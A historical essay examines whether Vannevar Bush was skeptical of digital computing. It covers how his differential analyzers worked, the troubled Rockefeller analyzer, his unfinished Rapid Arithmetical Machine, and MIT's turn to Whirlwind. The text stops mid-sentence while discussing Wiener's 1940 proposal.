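# Vannevar Bush's skepticism of digital computing and the shift from analog machines

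## How analog and digital machines compute, and Bush's differential analyzer of 1931

Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) was an American electrical engineer who built the best-known computing machines of the 1930s and directed American scientific research during the Second World War. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and became its vice-president and dean of engineering in 1932. In 1939 he moved to Washington as president of the Carnegie Institution, a private organization for scientific research. From 1940 he chaired the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which put civilian scientists to work on weapons. From 1941 he headed the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which took over the committee.

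Bush built analog computing machines, which were later replaced by digital ones. The first electronic digital machines appeared while he was running the country's war research. Many people therefore remember Bush, a pioneer of computing, as a skeptic who failed to see the modern computer coming. Explaining that reputation and judging whether he deserves it require understanding what the two kinds of machine do, because in 1931 there were good reasons to build an analog one.

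### Two ways to represent a number

An analog computer represents a number by a continuous physical quantity, such as the angle through which a shaft has turned. Doubling the number doubles the angle, and every value in between has its own shaft position. A digital computer represents a number by separate digits and calculates by doing arithmetic on them. Each digit has a fixed set of possible states, ten in decimal and two in binary, with no valid state between two neighbors. Digital machines follow the same rules of arithmetic that children learn at school, as the historian of computing Thomas Haigh (2023) explains in *Defining Digitalities I*. The distinction does not depend on whether a machine is electronic. An abacus is digital, and after the war several companies sold electronic analog computers.

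The distinction between analog and digital machines is much older than those terms. Charles Care's *A Chronology of Analogue Computing* recounts a late nineteenth-century exchange about "continuous" and "discontinuous" calculating machines. Henry Babbage, whose father Charles had designed mechanical calculating engines, predicted that arithmetical machines would make nearly all the continuous ones obsolete. The engineer Hele Shaw disagreed, saying that the two kinds did different work and that every attempt to do continuous work with trains of counting wheels had failed. Babbage was eventually proved right, but Hele Shaw's view prevailed for more than fifty years, including the period when Bush built his machines.

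The earliest known pairing of "analog" and "digital" is in a 1942 memo by George Stibitz, a Bell Labs researcher who was advising the NDRC on machines to aim anti-aircraft guns. A year earlier John Mauchly, who later helped design the electronic digital computer ENIAC, had sorted machines into "analog" and "impulse" types. Other writers preferred "continuous" and "discrete", or spoke of machines that measure and machines that count. According to Kline's *Inventing an analog past and a digital future in computing* (2019), American usage had settled by 1950, and scientists and engineers used the two words to contrast a past, represented by Bush's analyzer, with a future, represented by ENIAC.

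In a 1936 lecture, Bush called digital devices "numerical machines". His title, *Instrumental Analysis* (1936), refers to any analysis that uses a device to supplement pure reasoning, not only to analog computing. He counted the abacus and the punched-card machine among such devices.

### From power lines to the analyzer

Bush came to computing through electric power. In the 1920s utilities were planning long, expensive transmission lines, and engineers had to predict how a line would behave when, for example, someone suddenly applied a voltage to one end. They knew the equations but had no convenient way to solve them. "I was thoroughly stuck," Bush recalled, as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Bush's Analog Solution*. In *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer*, the historian Larry Owens describes the usual procedure for one important case. An engineer multiplied two functions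 together from tables, plotted the product by hand, and measured the area under the curve with a planimeter, which gives the area of a shape when someone traces its outline.

Early in 1925 Bush suggested that a graduate student, Herbert Stewart, build a machine to record these areas. Stewart's device used an ordinary watt-hour meter, which multiplies two electrical quantities and keeps a running total. Another student, Harold Hazen, then sketched a second stage made from a wheel and a disc. Bush saw that the two stages together could solve second-order differential equations, which involve the rate of change of a rate of change, like those for a falling body. The resulting machine was accurate to within several percent. Bush disliked its mixture of electrical and mechanical parts, and by the fall of 1928 he had money from MIT for a new machine that would use only wheels and discs. The new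 machine, the differential analyzer, cost about $25,000.

Its central part was the integrator, a device that adds up one quantity continuously while another changes. A hardened steel disc lies flat and turns. A small upright wheel rests on it, at some distance from the center. Near the center the surface beneath the wheel moves slowly, so the wheel barely turns; farther out it turns faster. At the exact center it stops, and on the other side it turns backward, which takes care of negative numbers. Suppose that the disc turns through a small angle dv while the wheel is at distance w from the center. A length w dv of the disc's surface passes under the wheel, and the wheel turns in proportion. The sum of all these small turns is the formula that Bush (1931), in *The Differential Analyzer*, gives for the unit:

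u = K ∫ w dv

Here u is the angle the wheel has turned, and K is a constant that depends on the dimensions of the parts. A screw moves the disc sideways under the wheel, changing w even while the disc is turning. Bush preferred integration to its opposite, differentiation, partly because small errors tend to cancel in a running total. If an operator's hand wobbled above and below a curve, most of the wobble disappeared from the result.

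The wheel's one serious weakness was that it could drive almost nothing. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had proposed in 1876 to solve differential equations by connecting integrators together, but a wheel that rests on a disc slips when it has to turn a train of shafts. Bush's tests showed that even a tiny resistance made the wheel turn slightly too little, and that the error grew roughly in proportion to the resistance.

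The torque amplifier, which C. W. Nieman had developed at the Bethlehem Steel Corporation, solved this problem. It works like a ship's capstan. A motor spins a drum that has a cord wrapped around it two and a half times. When the wheel's shaft pulls lightly on one end of the cord, the cord tightens, the drum drags it along by friction, and the other end pulls hard on the output shaft. A second drum, spinning the opposite way, does the same for the other direction of rotation. The output shaft therefore copies the wheel's motion, while the motor supplies the power.

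Bush put two such stages in series, with silk-braided fishline in the first and heavy cord in the second, and multiplied the turning force about 10,000 times. At that level the amplifiers tended to oscillate violently, "ending usually in disaster", until he fitted a loose flywheel to damp the motion. In forty test runs under various loads, one complete integrator had an average error of 0.032 percent.

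With that, one integrator could drive another, but a chain of integrators still only adds up whatever someone feeds into it. What makes it solve an equation is "back-coupling", the connection of an output back to an input. One of Bush's examples was a body thrown straight up against air resistance proportional to its speed. If x is its height, t the time, g the pull of gravity and k the strength of the resistance, then

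d²x/dt² = −(k dx/dt + g)

The operator assigns one long shaft to time, one to velocity (dx/dt) and one to height. One integrator adds up velocity over time to give height. Gears multiply the velocity by k, and another set adds g. A second integrator adds up this sum over time, with the sign reversed, to give velocity. The operator connects this output to the shaft that was assumed to carry velocity, so the machine can move only as the equation allows. The operator sets the starting height by positioning the recording pen, and the starting velocity by positioning a disc. A motor turns the time shaft, which drives the rest of the machine, and the pen draws height against time.

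The machine had six integrators and eighteen long shafts, enough for equations up to the sixth order. A realistic complication, such as air resistance that followed an irregular measured curve, added very little work, though it might have made the problem hopeless to solve on paper. An assistant sat at an input table and turned a crank to keep a pointer on a plot of the curve.

### One equation, solved both ways

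A very small problem shows the contrast with digital calculation most clearly. The equation dy/dx = y describes a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size. If y = 1 at x = 0, then at x = 1 the exact value of y is e, about 2.718.

On the analyzer this takes a single integrator coupled to itself, which Bush called the simplest kind of back-coupling. The x shaft turns the disc. The y shaft sets the wheel's distance from the center, and the wheel's output drives the y shaft. The operator sets the wheel's starting distance to represent 1 and starts the motor. As y grows, the wheel sits farther out and turns faster, so y grows faster still. When the x shaft reaches 1, the operator reads the answer from the y shaft. Bush gave the precision of the individual units as one part in 1,000 and expected the whole machine to be somewhat less precise. If the integrator ran fast or slow by one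 part in 1,000, the reading would be off by about 0.003.

Because a digital calculation cannot let y grow continuously, it divides the interval into steps and treats the rate of growth as constant within each. With ten steps, y grows at rate 1 for the first tenth and reaches 1.1, then at rate 1.1 for the second tenth and reaches 1.21, and so on. Each of n steps multiplies y by (1 + 1/n), so the final answer is (1 + 1/n)ⁿ. This is always too low, because the true rate rises during every step.

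| Steps | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.594 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 2.705 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 2.717 | 0.001 |

Taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to about a tenth. Roughly 500 steps match the analyzer's accuracy of one part in 1,000, and taking more steps and carrying more digits improves the answer further. More efficient stepping rules, some of them well known by 1931, need far fewer steps, but they also require more arithmetic for greater accuracy.

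The way to make an analog machine more accurate is to use better parts. Bush tested the analyzer on an equation whose solution, plotted in a certain way, is a perfect circle. Slack in the gears turned the circle into a spiral whose radius changed by about one percent on each turn. After he added a unit to compensate for the slack, the pen retraced its circle for several turns without visibly thickening the line, but the radius still drifted by one percent after an hour. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's other principal designer, worked on a later analyzer of the same type and met a similar limit, which he attributes to slippage of the integrator wheels in Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*. Bush got around this limit by fitting a formula to the machine's first solution, using the machine again to find only the small difference between the formula and the true solution, and adding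 the two. This gave about four correct figures but required a second run and a good deal of arithmetic by hand.

So analog precision depends on how well people can make the parts, and digital precision on how many operations they have time to perform. In 1931, a person who needed half a minute per step at a desk calculator would have spent more than eight hours on the thousand steps above, which solve about the easiest differential equation there is. The analyzer produced a typical solution to a much harder one in about ten minutes. Numerical methods now dominate because a computer can take millions of small steps (Two-Bit History, 2020), but nobody had such a machine when Bush made his choice.

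### Copies, uses and labor

Other laboratories soon wanted their own analyzers. Owens lists copies at General Electric, the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground and the universities of Pennsylvania, California and Texas, and others in England, Ireland, Germany, Norway and Russia. The one at Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering was 28 feet long and weighed three tons, according to Time's *Three Ton Brain*. The physicist Douglas Hartree came to MIT to study the original, and at Manchester he had a small version made from Meccano, a children's construction toy, for about £20. It worked, though it was less accurate, and Manchester later acquired a full-scale machine. Bissell (2004) notes that researchers used the Manchester analyzer during the war to study radar propagation and projectile paths.

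Most of the early problems at MIT came from electrical engineering. By 1935 users had also brought problems from atomic physics, astrophysics and seismology, and Hartree had used the machine to calculate the electric field inside a mercury atom. Students wrote thirty-six theses, four of them doctoral, on Bush's machines and their applications between 1926 and 1935.

The ten-minute solution was only the last stage of the job. Someone first had to draw a diagram of the connections, choose scales so that no part would reach the end of its range, and plot any curves for the input tables. Bush allowed an hour or two for planning a moderately complex problem, not counting the plotting, and a few more hours for connecting the shafts. This preparation was worthwhile when one arrangement could produce a whole family of solutions, as in an early trial that produced about a hundred in five days. Hard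 problems took far longer. In the 1930s, the Belgian cosmologist Georges Lemaître and the MIT physicist Manuel Vallarta used the analyzer to trace the paths of cosmic rays through the Earth's magnetic field, which occupied five staff members and eighteen students for thirty weeks. By then Bush was planning a larger machine that would change from one problem to the next automatically, as a telephone exchange switches calls.

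## The Rockefeller Differential Analyzer and the digital machines that replaced it

In March 1936 Bush told Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation, that the larger analyzer he was planning was easily in reach. Owens reports that it was to have automatic electrical connections between its units, more precise integrators, and a "function unit" that could accept a mathematical function as digits.

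Each quantity travelled from one unit to the next as an electrical signal instead of through a steel shaft. At the receiving end, a servomechanism (a motor that keeps correcting its position until it matches a signal) turned a shaft to the correct angle. A wire is much easier to reroute than a shaft because a relay (a switch operated by an electromagnet) can connect or disconnect it almost at once. Operators set up problems with punched paper tape and telephone relays, according to the Computer History Museum's *RDA Component*.

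Bush intended the function unit to replace the assistant who turned a crank to follow a plotted curve. The unit would receive the curve as coded digits and convert them into a continuous electrical signal for the rest of the machine to use in its analog calculation.

The machine weighed almost a hundred tons and contained some two thousand vacuum tubes, several thousand relays and 150 motors. Despite its electronic parts, its mathematics still depended on wheels turning against discs, as in the 1931 analyzer.

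### Money and delay

Weaver first heard of Bush's analyzer in 1932 from Svein Rosseland, a Norwegian astrophysicist who wanted Rockefeller money for one of his own. He visited MIT that November and came away "very much impressed". Bush had told him that a machine only twice as big could solve the three-body problem, which asks how three bodies move when each attracts the others by gravity. Bush also worried about competition from Rosseland and Hartree. "With all modesty," he wrote to Weaver, "this radical development should be in my own hands." The Depression held the foundation back until 1935. Owens's account gives these sums:

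| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rockefeller Foundation | $10,000 | Study of the improved analyzer |
| 1936 | Rockefeller Foundation | $85,000 | Three years of construction |
| 1939 | Carnegie Corporation | $45,000 | Two years of the new Center of Analysis |
| 1942 | Rockefeller Foundation | $25,000 | Offered to keep the project alive |
| 1946 | Rockefeller Foundation | $100,000 | Study of electronic computer design |

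The Computer History Museum's *Rockefeller Differential Analyzer* gives a much larger figure, a single "staggering" grant of $230,500. The four Rockefeller sums above total $220,000, so the museum's figure is probably everything the foundation gave or promised MIT for computing, though that leaves $10,500 unexplained. If so, it includes the $100,000 for studying the analyzer's electronic competitors, and about $120,000 to $130,000 went to the analyzer itself.

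The three-year grant should have produced a machine by 1939. The integrators and servomechanisms gave little trouble, but the function unit was still incomplete at the end of the war, and automatic control was the most frustrating part. Bush wanted the machine to work on several problems at once. If one problem was using six integrators and another four, then when the first finished, the machine had to release the six, check whether they were enough for the next problem in line, and connect them correctly, all without disturbing the four still turning.

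People had made these decisions on the 1931 machine, because they assembled effectively a new machine for each equation. Now Bush's group had to build the decisions into the equipment. Owens calls this a software problem, and the comparison is fair because a modern computer's operating system allocates resources among programs. Nobody at MIT had experience with anything like it. By January 1939, Weaver was noting "extraordinarily complicated difficulties" in his diary.

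Bush's work as vice-president and dean took more and more of his time, and he left the daily work on the analyzer to his colleague Samuel Caldwell even before he moved to Washington. Caldwell became director of the Center of Analysis, the unit that housed MIT's computing machines. By February 1941, most of the center's research effort was going into an electronic arithmetic machine, a separate project that Bush had started.

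Caldwell first demonstrated the unfinished analyzer on December 13, 1941, six days after the Japanese bombed Pearl Harbor. The machine was two and a half years late. A few months later MIT's president, Karl Compton, threatened to suspend the project unless the analyzer could support itself by October. Weaver's offer of another $25,000 helped save it. By March 1943 the center's whole staff was doing war work, and about half of the machine was running.

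### Shells, tables and the race for speed

During the war the Rockefeller analyzer calculated the profiles of radar antennas and helped to prepare firing tables, which tell a gun crew what angle to set for a given range. Every combination of gun and shell needs its own table, and every table requires many trajectories. Paul Ceruzzi (1983) explains in *Faster, Faster* that no simple formula gives a shell's path, because air resistance changes with the shell's speed. Someone has to calculate the path step by step or use an analyzer to trace it.

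This made the time for one trajectory a natural measure of a computing machine:

| Method | Time for one trajectory | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | Several hours to 12 hours | Reported |
| Differential analyzer of the 1931 type | About 20 minutes | Reported |
| Bell relay computer | Up to about 2 hours | Estimated |
| IBM relay calculator | Up to about 25 minutes | Estimated |
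| ENIAC | 20 to 30 seconds | Reported |

Ceruzzi writes that calculating a shell's trajectory took "at least several hours" by hand, twenty minutes on the analyzer at Pennsylvania's Moore School, and twenty seconds on ENIAC at its public dedication in February 1946, less time than a real shell would have taken to land. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives twelve hours by desk calculator and thirty seconds by ENIAC.

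The relay figures are much rougher estimates, made by scaling up ENIAC's twenty seconds according to how long each machine took to multiply. This is a reasonable first guess because multiplication took up most of a digital machine's computing time, according to *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945). ENIAC originally needed 2.8 milliseconds for a multiplication. *Preparation of Problems for the BRL Calculating Machines* (Harrison, Holberton and Lotkin, 1949), a guide to the computers at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, gives about one second for the Bell machine and about 0.2 seconds for the IBM machine. The relay estimates are probably too high, because the guide advises using fewer and larger steps on a slow machine.

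These times exclude preparation, which could take several days for an unfamiliar equation on the Aberdeen analyzer and took a day or two on ENIAC in its original form. Firing tables suited both machines because one setup served many trajectories.

Owens writes that at the end of the war the Rockefeller analyzer was "the most important computer in existence in the United States." He admits that the digital pioneers would disagree, but defends the claim on the grounds that ENIAC was not yet operating and the relay machines were significantly slower at computing trajectories.

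He is right about ENIAC. Eckert and colleagues still described it as in the test stage at the end of November 1945, and it ran its first real problem in December.

The point about relay machines is less certain. By the estimate above, the Bell computer was much slower than an analyzer, but the IBM calculators, which reached Aberdeen early in 1945, were about as fast as one. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the Aberdeen analyzer was "neither quite as fast nor as accurate" as the laboratory's digital machines, two of which used relays. However, that analyzer was of the older type, so the comparison may not hold for the Rockefeller machine.

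The Rockefeller analyzer was bigger and far more ambitious than the Army's two older analyzers, but it would be hard to show that it contributed more to the war. It was only half working in March 1943. According to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), the Army met its need for tables with the older machines, one at Aberdeen and one at the Moore School, which ran day and night throughout the war. The Aberdeen machine calculated almost nothing but trajectories. All three analyzers were Bush's designs or copies of them, and during the war, anyone who judged computers by their output had good reason to prefer analog ones.

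### What ENIAC changed

The Army paid for ENIAC because its two analyzers could not keep up with the demand for tables, even with the help of some two hundred human computers and a punched-card group. ENIAC cost $486,804, about twice the museum's figure for all the Rockefeller money. It could perform 5,000 additions or 357 multiplications a second on ten-digit numbers, while the Aberdeen analyzer was accurate to three or four digits. Ceruzzi calculates that ENIAC could do more in one hour than the Bell Labs Model V relay computer could do in fifteen days of continuous running.

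ENIAC was awkward in other ways. It had about 18,000 tubes, and many people doubted that so many would ever work at the same time. Once its operators learned to leave the tubes switched on, it ran for about twenty hours between tube failures. Its electronic memory held only twenty numbers, and its first job, a secret calculation for the hydrogen bomb, needed a million punched cards for data that would not fit in memory. To change problems, people had to unplug and reconnect cables. In 1948 engineers at Aberdeen arranged for it to take instructions from banks of switches instead. This cut the set-up time to a few hours but slowed the machine, and by 1949 a multiplication took about 12 milliseconds, roughly four times as long as before.

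ENIAC's speed was impressive, but its builders thought its greatest advantage over an analyzer was the range of problems it could handle. Eckert and colleagues conceded that differential analyzers were "exceedingly rapid", but objected that an analyzer performs all the operations of a calculation at the same time, each on its own equipment, so the number of integrators limits the size of the problem. A digital machine reuses the same multiplier, so a longer calculation just takes more time, provided there is somewhere to store the intermediate results.

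Their main example was the airflow around a pointed shell traveling faster than sound. The equations involve rates of change in two directions, and the proposed solution required about 90 multiplications at each of a thousand points. ENIAC would take about five minutes to do the arithmetic and about twenty to punch the results onto cards. A full study would need about 250 such solutions, which would take ENIAC about 125 hours under ideal conditions. They estimated that the same study would take about 8,000 hours on an electromechanical digital machine that took one second per multiplication. They argued that nobody would wait that long and that the laboratory would go back to wind tunnels and test firings.

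Hartree, who had built a copy of Bush's analyzer from Meccano, used ENIAC between April and July 1946 for another problem of high-speed airflow, which he had already worked on with a differential analyzer. ENIAC's memory was too small for the method he first had in mind, so he found another that suited the machine. He divided the problem into 250 intervals and got answers to seven decimal places.

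### The limits of moving parts

Richard Taylor, who had helped build the analyzer, made the clearest case against it at MIT. He had worked on its function unit and automatic control, and had supervised the Center of Analysis while Caldwell was busy with the NDRC. In an April 1946 memorandum, as Owens summarizes it, Taylor pointed out that the analyzer was good at differential equations but poor at arithmetic, and that the inertia of its moving parts limited its speed and accuracy.

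It seems odd that a machine capable of advanced calculus should have trouble with multiplication. The reason is that an analyzer built from integrators has to multiply by integrating. If two quantities u and v are both changing, their product is

uv = ∫ u dv + ∫ v du

when both start from zero. (Otherwise the operator adds the starting value of the product.) One integrator calculates the first term, a second integrator calculates the other, and a set of gears adds them. Every product of two changing quantities therefore uses up two integrators that the equation may need elsewhere. Division is worse, because the machine first has to generate 1/v and then multiply by it. Harrison and colleagues warned anyone bringing a problem to the Aberdeen analyzer that an equation with many multiplications or divisions might not be suitable. On ENIAC a multiplication was one of the built-in operations.

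Inertia was a more basic limit. Shafts and discs have mass, so they cannot change speed instantly, and driving them harder puts more strain on the connections meant to keep them moving together. An operator could get a more precise answer by using more turns of a shaft to represent each unit of a quantity. With ten turns per unit instead of one, the same small slip in the shaft's angle causes only a tenth of the error. But at the same shaft speed the run takes ten times as long, and the parts have limited travel. The screw that moved an integrator on the Aberdeen machine allowed only forty turns. The Rockefeller machine had better integrators than its predecessor, but better engineering could only ease the trade-off between speed and accuracy, not remove it, while the integrators had moving parts. ENIAC represented its digits by the states of vacuum tubes, which had no heavy parts to accelerate.

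### MIT changes course

Caldwell did not want to give the analyzer up. He and Bush had published a description of it in 1945 and promised a series of papers on its innovations. But he could see the work on electronic computers at Pennsylvania and at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the mathematician John von Neumann was working on one. Early in 1946 Caldwell proposed that MIT build one too. The Center of Analysis would design it, the new Research Laboratory of Electronics would supply the basic components, and the mathematics department would contribute the theory. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $100,000 for a two-year study. Caldwell expected the center to keep using the analyzer.

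The partnership never came together. The electronics laboratory was fully occupied with military contracts, and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician Caldwell was counting on, had little interest in cooperating. Caldwell also had problems within the center, because Taylor had enjoyed running it and thought he should continue. In March 1947 Weaver was complaining that the "time for mathematical thinking" was "fast slipping away".

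Meanwhile another MIT laboratory, with far more money, was building a computer. The Servomechanisms Laboratory had grown to almost a hundred people during the war, and in the winter of 1944 it had agreed with the Navy to develop a flight simulator that engineers could use in designing aircraft. Its director, Gordon Brown, gave the job to a young research assistant named Jay Forrester. A pilot would sit in a cockpit and move the controls, and a computer would work out how the airplane should respond.

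Forrester at first intended to use an analyzer for the flight simulator, but he soon decided that a mechanical one would be too slow. A trajectory calculation can take twenty minutes and still be useful, but a simulated airplane has to respond as quickly as a real one. This is a "real-time" problem, in which a correct answer is useless if it arrives late. Forrester's group switched to a fast electronic digital computer, called Whirlwind, and before long had set aside the cockpit and the rest of the simulator to concentrate on it.

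The Navy allotted Forrester $875,000 in 1945–46 alone, almost nine times what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for Caldwell's whole study. By 1949 he was spending $100,000 a month. Compton saw no point in having two such projects at MIT, so he gave back the $50,000 that the institute had already spent from the Rockefeller grant. He told Weaver that Whirlwind was meeting the same goals with such "vigor", and on a so much larger scale, that it would be "foolish" to keep using the foundation's money.

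Owens dates Compton's decision to the spring of 1946, but the letter he cites is dated June 26, 1947. The later date must be right, because Owens places the decision halfway through the two-year study, which had barely begun in the spring of 1946, and because Weaver was still pressing MIT in March 1947 to find mathematicians for the study.

Whirlwind was working by 1951. In March 1950, Caldwell had gone to Weaver's home to discuss what to do about the analyzer. They agreed that nobody in 1936 had expected "computer science" to overtake Bush's project so quickly. Caldwell said the analyzer was "essentially obsolete" and that the whole program had "become a real burden on MIT".

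The sources disagree about when the machine stopped. MIT's *Differential Analyzer [Transcription of Video]* has it shut down by 1950. The Computer History Museum says that MIT had moved to digital machines by then but that the analyzer operated until 1954. The later date is more convincing because Frank Verzuh, whom Owens consulted in 1982, also dated its dismantling to 1954. At Aberdeen, the Army was still using the older analyzer in 1949 alongside ENIAC and the relay machines, and still recommended it for ordinary differential equations when three or four digits were enough.

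## What Bush did about digital computing before and during the war

Bush's largest machine was obsolete by 1950, which can suggest that he had been skeptical of digital computers all along. But "skeptical" could mean several things. He might have doubted that digital computers would work, because they needed so many unreliable parts, or expected them to work but not in time to help win the war. He might have preferred analog machines for scientific problems while accepting digital ones for bookkeeping. Or he might have had no interest in digital computers.

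Each of these needs its own evidence. Refusing to fund a computer in 1943 is evidence of technical doubt only if the reason was technical, since the same person might have funded it in peacetime. A committee's refusal also may not reflect the opinion of the head of the organization.

### The 1936 lecture

The best evidence that Bush preferred analog machines for science is *Instrumental Analysis*, his January 1936 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He began with cost, arguing that a complicated machine is reliable only if a great deal of work has gone into each part. A company might spend thousands of dollars perfecting a relay that it could later make for a few cents, if it made hundreds of thousands of them. Banks and insurance companies bought enough equipment to justify this expense, and they and other users went through four billion punched cards a year. But ordinary business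 needed only arithmetic. A machine for higher mathematics might be useful in only a few laboratories, so no company had developed one in the same way.

Bush next addressed precision. "No applied mathematics except arithmetic is ever exact," he said, so a device for higher mathematics had only to be accurate enough for its application. Though inexact, it could handle equations that formal methods could not solve. A coefficient could follow any curve that someone could plot, even one with sudden jumps. Bush concluded that these machines were just as interesting and important as the arithmetical ones, and that "ultimately their influence may be as great or greater", at first among scientists.

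The points about markets and precision were reasonable in 1936. The weak part of the argument was Bush's mostly unstated assumption that higher mathematics needs its own kind of machine. A long series of additions and multiplications can do the work of an integrator, as Bush knew. He told his audience that arithmetic alone could accomplish "quite a lot" if a machine could do it "rapidly enough" and combine the operations conveniently. His example was Charles Babbage's difference engine, which could fill in an entire mathematical table from a few starting entries. His preference for analog machines therefore depended on how fast machines could do arithmetic, which engineers could improve.

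Bush also asked for a better digital machine. In a punched-card office, each machine did one kind of operation, and clerks carried stacks of cards from machine to machine. Bush proposed a "master card" that would specify the operations, their order, the numbers to use and where to put the results. People would then only have to record the data and describe the procedure. He said it was "time that a numerical machine were built" whose sequence of operations the user could vary at will. He expected someone to work out the master control soon if there was enough commercial demand.

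Randell (1982) points out in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* that this is close to what Howard Aiken persuaded IBM to do from 1937 onward. The result was the Harvard Mark I of 1944, the first American program-controlled calculator.

Bush used digital machines as the standard for analog ones. Near the end of the lecture, he looked forward to a time when equation solvers might be as rapid, reliable and versatile as "the arithmetical machines of commerce". The lecture supports the view that he favored analog methods for science, but he did not suggest in it that digital machines would not work.

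### The Rapid Arithmetical Machine

Soon after the lecture, Bush began to design an electronic digital computer, the Rapid Arithmetical Machine. As far as Randell knew, no earlier project had investigated how to build one. Bush seems to have set out his ideas in memoranda in 1937 and 1938, but historians have searched extensively for these and not found them. They know about the design from some letters, a progress memorandum that Bush wrote in March 1940, and two reports by W. H. Radford, an engineer on the project.

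The machine was to read three punched paper tapes. The A tape held the data, with one row for each calculation. The B tape held constants. It stayed still during a calculation, and each row had its own reading head, so the machine could read any constant immediately. The C tape held the program.

Suppose someone wanted the value of ax² + b for a thousand values of x. The A tape would hold the thousand values, and the B tape would hold a and b. The C tape would contain instructions to multiply x by itself, multiply the result by a, add b and print. The machine would run through the C tape once, move to the next row of the A tape, and run through the C tape again.

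Each row of the C tape was one instruction, divided into several fields. Each field had a single hole, and the hole's position indicated which operation to perform or which register (a store for one number) to use. The registers and arithmetic units were fully electronic. Relays, which were slower, handled the program, the input and the output.

The design apparently had no conditional branching, the ability to choose the next instruction based on a result just calculated. Without it, a program to trace a shell's path could not stop when the shell reached the ground, so someone would have to fix the number of steps in advance. Babbage had considered branching essential a century earlier, and ENIAC had it. According to *The Electronic Computers, Part 3*, an online history, ENIAC's central control could switch among as many as six sequences of operations during a calculation.

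In his 1940 memorandum, Bush estimated that the machine would multiply two six-digit numbers in about 0.2 seconds, with circuits that ran at 10,000 pulses a second. ENIAC originally took 2.8 milliseconds to multiply ten-digit numbers, which is about seventy times faster. The IBM relay calculators at Aberdeen also took roughly 0.2 seconds per multiplication in 1945.

The Rapid Arithmetical Machine, as Bush planned it in 1940, would have multiplied roughly seventy times more slowly than ENIAC. If ENIAC took twenty seconds to calculate a trajectory, Bush's machine would have taken about 24 minutes, compared with fifteen to twenty for an ordinary differential analyzer. This rough comparison suggests that his machine would have given more digits than an analyzer and done arithmetic much more easily, but would not have solved a typical differential equation any faster. That helps explain how Bush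 could work on both kinds of machine at once and still expect scientists to go on using analog ones.

The National Cash Register Company (NCR) paid for the work at first, and the NDRC paid later. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of *Creating the Computer*, Bush conceived the machine and Caldwell supervised the project. NCR did similar research at its own laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma had built a prototype electronic calculator by 1940.

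At MIT, Radford concentrated on the basic circuits, including a counter and a "stepping ring" that would store one decimal digit. The circuits worked, but nobody ever assembled a complete machine. W. P. Overbeck took over in late 1939 and spent about a year devising special tubes so that the machine would need fewer tubes overall. Overbeck left for the atomic bomb project in early 1942, and the work stopped.

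The NDRC's funding is important evidence that Bush thought an electronic digital computer could work. The committee was created in 1940, and Bush either chaired it or headed its parent organization for the whole time that it could have funded the project. He probably would not have let it support a machine that he thought was impossible. Randell mentions no attempt to replace Overbeck, although Bush was by then in an excellent position to find another engineer, which suggests that Bush thought the project could wait. He may instead have lost interest, but he was responsible for radar, the bomb and much else, and it would have been hard to justify assigning scarce electronics experts to a machine that was still years from completion.

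Randell asked T. H. Flowers, the chief designer of Colossus, to read the surviving reports. Colossus was the British electronic codebreaking machine that came two years before ENIAC. Flowers replied in 1979 that he had "no doubt that their proposals were practical" and "hardly any doubt" that the project, if continued, would ultimately have produced "something like the ENIAC". He was well qualified to judge whether the circuits would have worked, but his comparison with ENIAC is more speculative, because the MIT design would first have needed much greater speed and branching. Randell believes MIT led the world in 1939.

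Bush also tried to make digital equipment faster in a secret project for the Navy. In the 1930s, naval officers consulted him about using punched-card equipment to break codes. He told them it was too slow, and a small group at MIT instead built a special-purpose machine that connected photoelectric sensors to standard punched-card equipment. *Military Roots* reports that the Navy had at least seven copies of the machine by the end of the war and that they were instrumental in breaking Japanese codes.

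### From the abandoned machine to Whirlwind

The Rapid Arithmetical Machine had some influence after 1942 through Perry Crawford, an MIT student who based his master's thesis on it. In 1942 he described an electronic digital calculator that would predict the position of a moving target and aim an anti-aircraft gun automatically. The design included an electronic multiplier and a simple memory on a magnetic disk.

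Eckert later said that this thesis prompted him and Mauchly to propose a magnetic disk that would hold both data and instructions. Randell says their January 1944 note is arguably the first documented proposal for a stored-program computer, one that keeps its program in the same memory as its data. ENIAC was programmed with cables and switches, but nearly all later computers store their programs in memory.

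Crawford also played a major part at MIT in persuading Forrester's group, which was still planning an analog computer for its flight simulator, to use digital electronics instead. The result was Whirlwind. Randell concludes that Bush influenced Whirlwind. The influence was indirect. Bush's project gave Crawford an example of electronic arithmetic, and Crawford applied the idea to problems that need an immediate answer. Bush's design, with its relays and paper tapes, would have been far too slow for a flight simulator.

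### Wiener's proposal of 1940

In September 1940 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whom Caldwell later hoped to recruit, sent Bush a proposal for another digital machine. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalls that he wanted to solve partial differential equations, which describe quantities that depend on more than one variable, such as the temperature of a metal plate, which varies with place and time. The differential analyzer worked well for ordinary differential equations, where everything depends on a single variable that one turning shaft can represent. With several variables, the main difficulty was representing the quantity at all. Wiener proposed scanning it point by point, as television scans a picture.

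Scanning greatly increases the amount of data. If a line has 100 points, a square grid with the same spacing has 10,000, and the machine may have to go over the grid many times. Wiener saw that each operation therefore had to be as fast as possible. It also had to be very accurate, or small errors would accumulate over so many repetitions and make the answer useless. An analyzer was too slow and not accurate enough for this.

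He made five recommendations:

- The adding and multiplying units should be digital.
- They should use electronic tubes instead of gears or relays.
- They should probably work in binary, as some Bell Labs equipment already did.
- The machine should carry out the whole sequence of operations, including any logical decisions, without human help.
- It should have a memory that could record, read and erase data quickly.

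Bush did not need to be told that an electronic digital machine was worth trying, because he had been planning one since at least 1937. But Wiener's proposal went well beyond it in some respects:

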